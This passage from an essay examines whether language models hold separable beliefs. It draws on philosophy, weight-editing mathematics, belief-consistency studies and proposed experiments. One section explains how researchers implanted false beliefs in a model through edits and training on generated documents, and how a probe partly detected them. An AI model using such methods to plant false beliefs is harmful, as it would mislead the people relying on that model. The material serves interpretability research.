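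A second network learned the same sixteen statements plus "fish have eggs". It differed from the first network throughout, and no particular difference corresponded to the belief that fish have eggs. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored statement caused a particular answer. They argue that if human memory works this way, which they don't claim, the beliefs of folk psychology don't exist.

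The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because training twice on the same sixteen statements from different random starting weights would also give two networks that differed throughout.

### Separate changes to shared weights

Facts that share weights can still be separable. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, and we want to change its output for one input k by d. We can replace W with

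W + d·kᵀ / (k·k)

where d·kᵀ is the matrix of products of each entry of d with each entry of k. The output for any other input x then changes by

d·(k·x) / (k·k)

The edit has no effect on the output for an input x at right angles to k, even if it changes every weight in the matrix. The codes in the small network overlap too much to isolate an edit this way. Editing its first layer for "dogs have fur" would carry 75% of the change over to "cats have fur" and 25% to "fish have scales". A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for many inputs that are nearly at right angles to each other, so whether a language model's stored facts are separable depends on how much their inputs overlap.

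Another reply is that beliefs are patterns of activation. In the first network, "dogs have fur" produced the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 in the hidden units, and each statement has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that patterns disappear but beliefs can last, since most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials and rarely think about it. The network's disposition to produce a pattern does last. But they argue that dispositions aren't separate causes, because we can't say that the one about the train contributed to an answer while the one about the hotel didn't.

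This is less convincing for a language model, which can represent several facts at once and use them in later steps. If a model recalls both that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, researchers can replace the activations for one fact and see whether the model still concludes that the butler is lying. The earlier experiment was a test of this kind, in which shifting a premise towards "false" changed the readings of related hypotheses. Beliefs could therefore be separate causes when they are active, even though they are stored in shared weights. Chalmers likewise thinks a network can have beliefs without an architecture built around them.

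### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling something inside a model belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* It is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence.* It gives consistent answers for a statement, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements.
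- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading it works for every subject.
- *Use.* The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

A direction that reverses when the subject changes fails the uniformity requirement, as the factuality direction did after the conversation about chakras. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers could shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and ask it what to take out in the rain. If the model uses that representation, it might recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella.

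The coherence requirement is holistic, because whether a state counts as the belief that Paris is in France depends on how the model represents "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is in France and Proust was French", so a single reading is not enough to identify the belief. This holism is fairly mild, since a model could be coherent about French geography and confused about chess.

Coherence is also too weak to identify belief by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "believed by most Westerners" can pass the same tests. The problem is clearest if we use the share of Westerners who believe a statement. If each person is consistent and has an opinion on everything, the shares for a statement and its negation add up to one. For any statements A and B,

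share(A or B) = share(A) + share(B) − share(A and B)

The shares of people who believe each claim obey the laws of probability, so a probe that tracked them would look coherent, but a probe that tracked only whether most people believe a claim might not. If 60% believe A and 60% believe B, as few as 20% may believe both, so each claim could have majority support while the combination does not. This can't happen with two claims that nearly everyone accepts, and those are the claims researchers usually test.

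Checking a probe's accuracy helps distinguish a probe for truth from one for majority opinion, since the latter will be wrong about popular misconceptions, but this works only where researchers know the right answer. Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds is harder than it sounds, because true beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, and the two will behave differently.

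In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) add that a state is a belief only if its purpose is to be true. Carrying information is not enough, since tracks in the snow carry information about animals but the snow doesn't know anything. A false belief is defective, but in a model trained only to predict text, a false internal state that improves the predictions is not. Hofweber and colleagues therefore doubt that such a model has beliefs, but think that further training for truthful answers can give it some. If so, a truth direction could stay exactly the same during that training and mark belief only afterwards, and measuring the activations alone would not reveal the difference.

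### Reading out a list of beliefs

Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal. A log of a chess program might record the goal of winning and then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q.

A truth probe can't produce such a log, because researchers have to supply each statement. Feature dictionaries don't need a list of statements, but they mostly find concepts, and even 34 million latents couldn't include one for every proposition. Chalmers is more hopeful about work by Feng and colleagues, in which one probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country. With 1,000 names and 200 countries, this method could cover 200,000 statements about who lives where. It suits atomism because it builds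 contents from parts that researchers can read separately. But so far it works only in simple, artificial settings, and it doesn't distinguish beliefs from goals.

Chalmers also distinguishes theories that explain a state's content by what normally causes the state, as atomists do, from theories that explain it by how the system uses the state, which often involves other concepts. He reports that the first kind works well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy, while the second often leaves the content undetermined. Philosophers increasingly combine the two. If they are right, the belief "this is red" may be easier to attribute on its own than "this country is a democracy".

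### What follows when one fact changes

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) examines whether changing one of a model's beliefs also changes the beliefs it entails and leaves unrelated ones alone. Early attempts to edit facts in a model's weights partly succeeded. Chalmers describes an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The model's outputs then included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

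Even after newer edits, models still get some logical consequences of the edited facts wrong. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that two models scored 33% and 50% on the consequences of successful edits, though these scores come from only nine and eight facts.

Edits also affect facts they shouldn't. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on three models, using 1,000 pairs of facts. They edited one fact in each pair and measured how far the model's predictions for the other shifted. The more similar the two facts' activations were before the edit, the larger the shift, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.92. The formula for editing a matrix predicts this pattern, because the unwanted change grows with k·x. However, the researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which probably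 raised the correlations. A shift in the predictions also doesn't always change the model's answer.

These edits fail in both directions, but the editing methods may be at fault. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to give Llama 3.3 70B a false belief, using 24 claims such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The methods were a persuasive prompt, weight edits with AlphaEdit, and further training on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the claim is true. The researchers then gave the model tasks that depended indirectly on the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

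AlphaEdit rarely produced the right consequences. The prompts and the documents usually did, except for the most absurd claims. The documents sometimes affected distant topics too. A model that had learned from them that gravity follows an inverse cube law also changed its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Yet the same model could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a text that stated it, so whether it believed the law depended on how they asked.

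The documents also described some implications of each claim, so the model may have learned some of these directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaEdit inserted the clauses of the same background description one by one and still failed. Training on paraphrases of the description also generalised less well than training on varied documents. Holists can say that a claim becomes a belief only when training connects it with many others. Atomists can reply that varied documents only help the model recall the same claim in more situations.

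The prompted models used the claim in other tasks, and a standard truth probe classified it as true, but they often gave it up when challenged, much as people do with suppositions. The probe may therefore detect what a model accepts for the moment, whether or not the model believes it. That would fit the way truth readings change with a model's role in a conversation.

Models trained on the documents usually defended the claim, so they are better candidates for holding the belief. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe, on a smaller model, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of five about earlier events. Parts of the probe responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims partly as hypothetical. The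 probe may also have responded to quirks of the documents, which used more words for surprise than ordinary web text.

Changing the consequences of a belief can also change the belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trains a separate copy of a model for each of six beliefs about personal worth, connection with others and competence, using the reactions that a person with that belief would have. Training on reactions alone also shifted the model's choices on questions about the beliefs themselves. This is some evidence against a strictly modular view, although the model may just have inferred what sort of person would react that way.

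### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' beliefs cohere without any editing. When a model agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird, they checked whether it also agreed that blackbirds have wings. They found no clear trend across the models of that time.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found a clear trend with a different test. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player has a secret role, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case, they asked every model sixteen questions about the same unknown. In three they asked how likely it was, and in thirteen they asked for a decision that depended on it, such as whether to test the patient.

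They then tried to explain all sixteen answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β·logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). The values of α and β can differ between questions, but β has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If one belief lies behind the answers, researchers should be able to estimate z from some of them and predict the rest.

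In the most capable models, predictions made this way ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. Giving each case two numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, the answer to one direct question about probability did over 90% as well as all the other answers together.

Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model should act at any probability above one third if the instructions state that threshold, if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or if it can win two points or lose one. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in this comparison, treated the three versions almost alike.

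This is good evidence that a capable model's answers about one event are consistent with each other. It doesn't show that the model's beliefs about different things are consistent, because all sixteen questions concern the same event. The answers could also agree because the model works out the probability afresh from the same case each time, without a lasting belief. Smolin and Wilder make no claim about what happens inside the model. Davidson could point out that a model needs to know a lot about kidneys and patients to answer such questions.

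The study also raises the question of who or what holds the belief. It could be the model (a set of weights), one instance of it (the weights plus the text of a particular conversation), or, as some philosophers suggest, a character the model is playing. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions made after another, but less well than answers given after the same reasoning as the decisions.

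It may make little sense to ask how strongly DeepSeek V3.2 believes that a certain player is the werewolf, since the strength of that belief could differ between conversations. It is more natural to attribute a belief about the location of Paris to the model itself, because training stored that information in the weights.

### Following a belief after changing it

Researchers could test whether a belief can change on its own by training a model on one false statement and none of its implications. Before training, they would list the statement's implications, independent facts about the same subject, and unrelated facts with similar activations. If the model's answers about the implications change when it reasons in writing, and its answers about the other facts stay the same, the model has stored the belief separately and works out the implications when needed. If its answers about the implications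 don't change even when it reasons in writing, it has probably learned only to repeat a sentence.

If training on the statement alone doesn't make the claim behave like other beliefs, researchers could add related statements until it does. Needing only a handful would suggest that beliefs come in small groups. Holism would gain support if the number needed kept growing as the tests covered more subjects.

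Researchers who implant a belief in a model should also check how it responds to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses with someone who has seen twenty in forty. If both started out treating every possible rate of heads as equally likely, both now expect heads with probability 0.5. One more head raises the first person's estimate to 0.6 and the second's only to about 0.51. In the models the paper tests, a rate stated in the prompt could resist all new evidence when the model was asked one question and count as much as 54 observations when it was asked another. An implanted fact might therefore produce the right answers but respond to new evidence quite differently from a fact the model learned normally.

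Researchers also need to test whether the attitude can be separated from the content. They could present many contents to a model as established facts, suppositions, wishes and events in a story, and look for a direction that separates the established facts from the rest. They would then move a supposition along this direction and see whether the model starts to rely on it outside the supposition. If the same direction works for contents that weren't used to find it, and leaves each content unchanged, then attitude and content are separable. If each content needs a new direction, researchers will have to find the attitude again for every belief they attribute.
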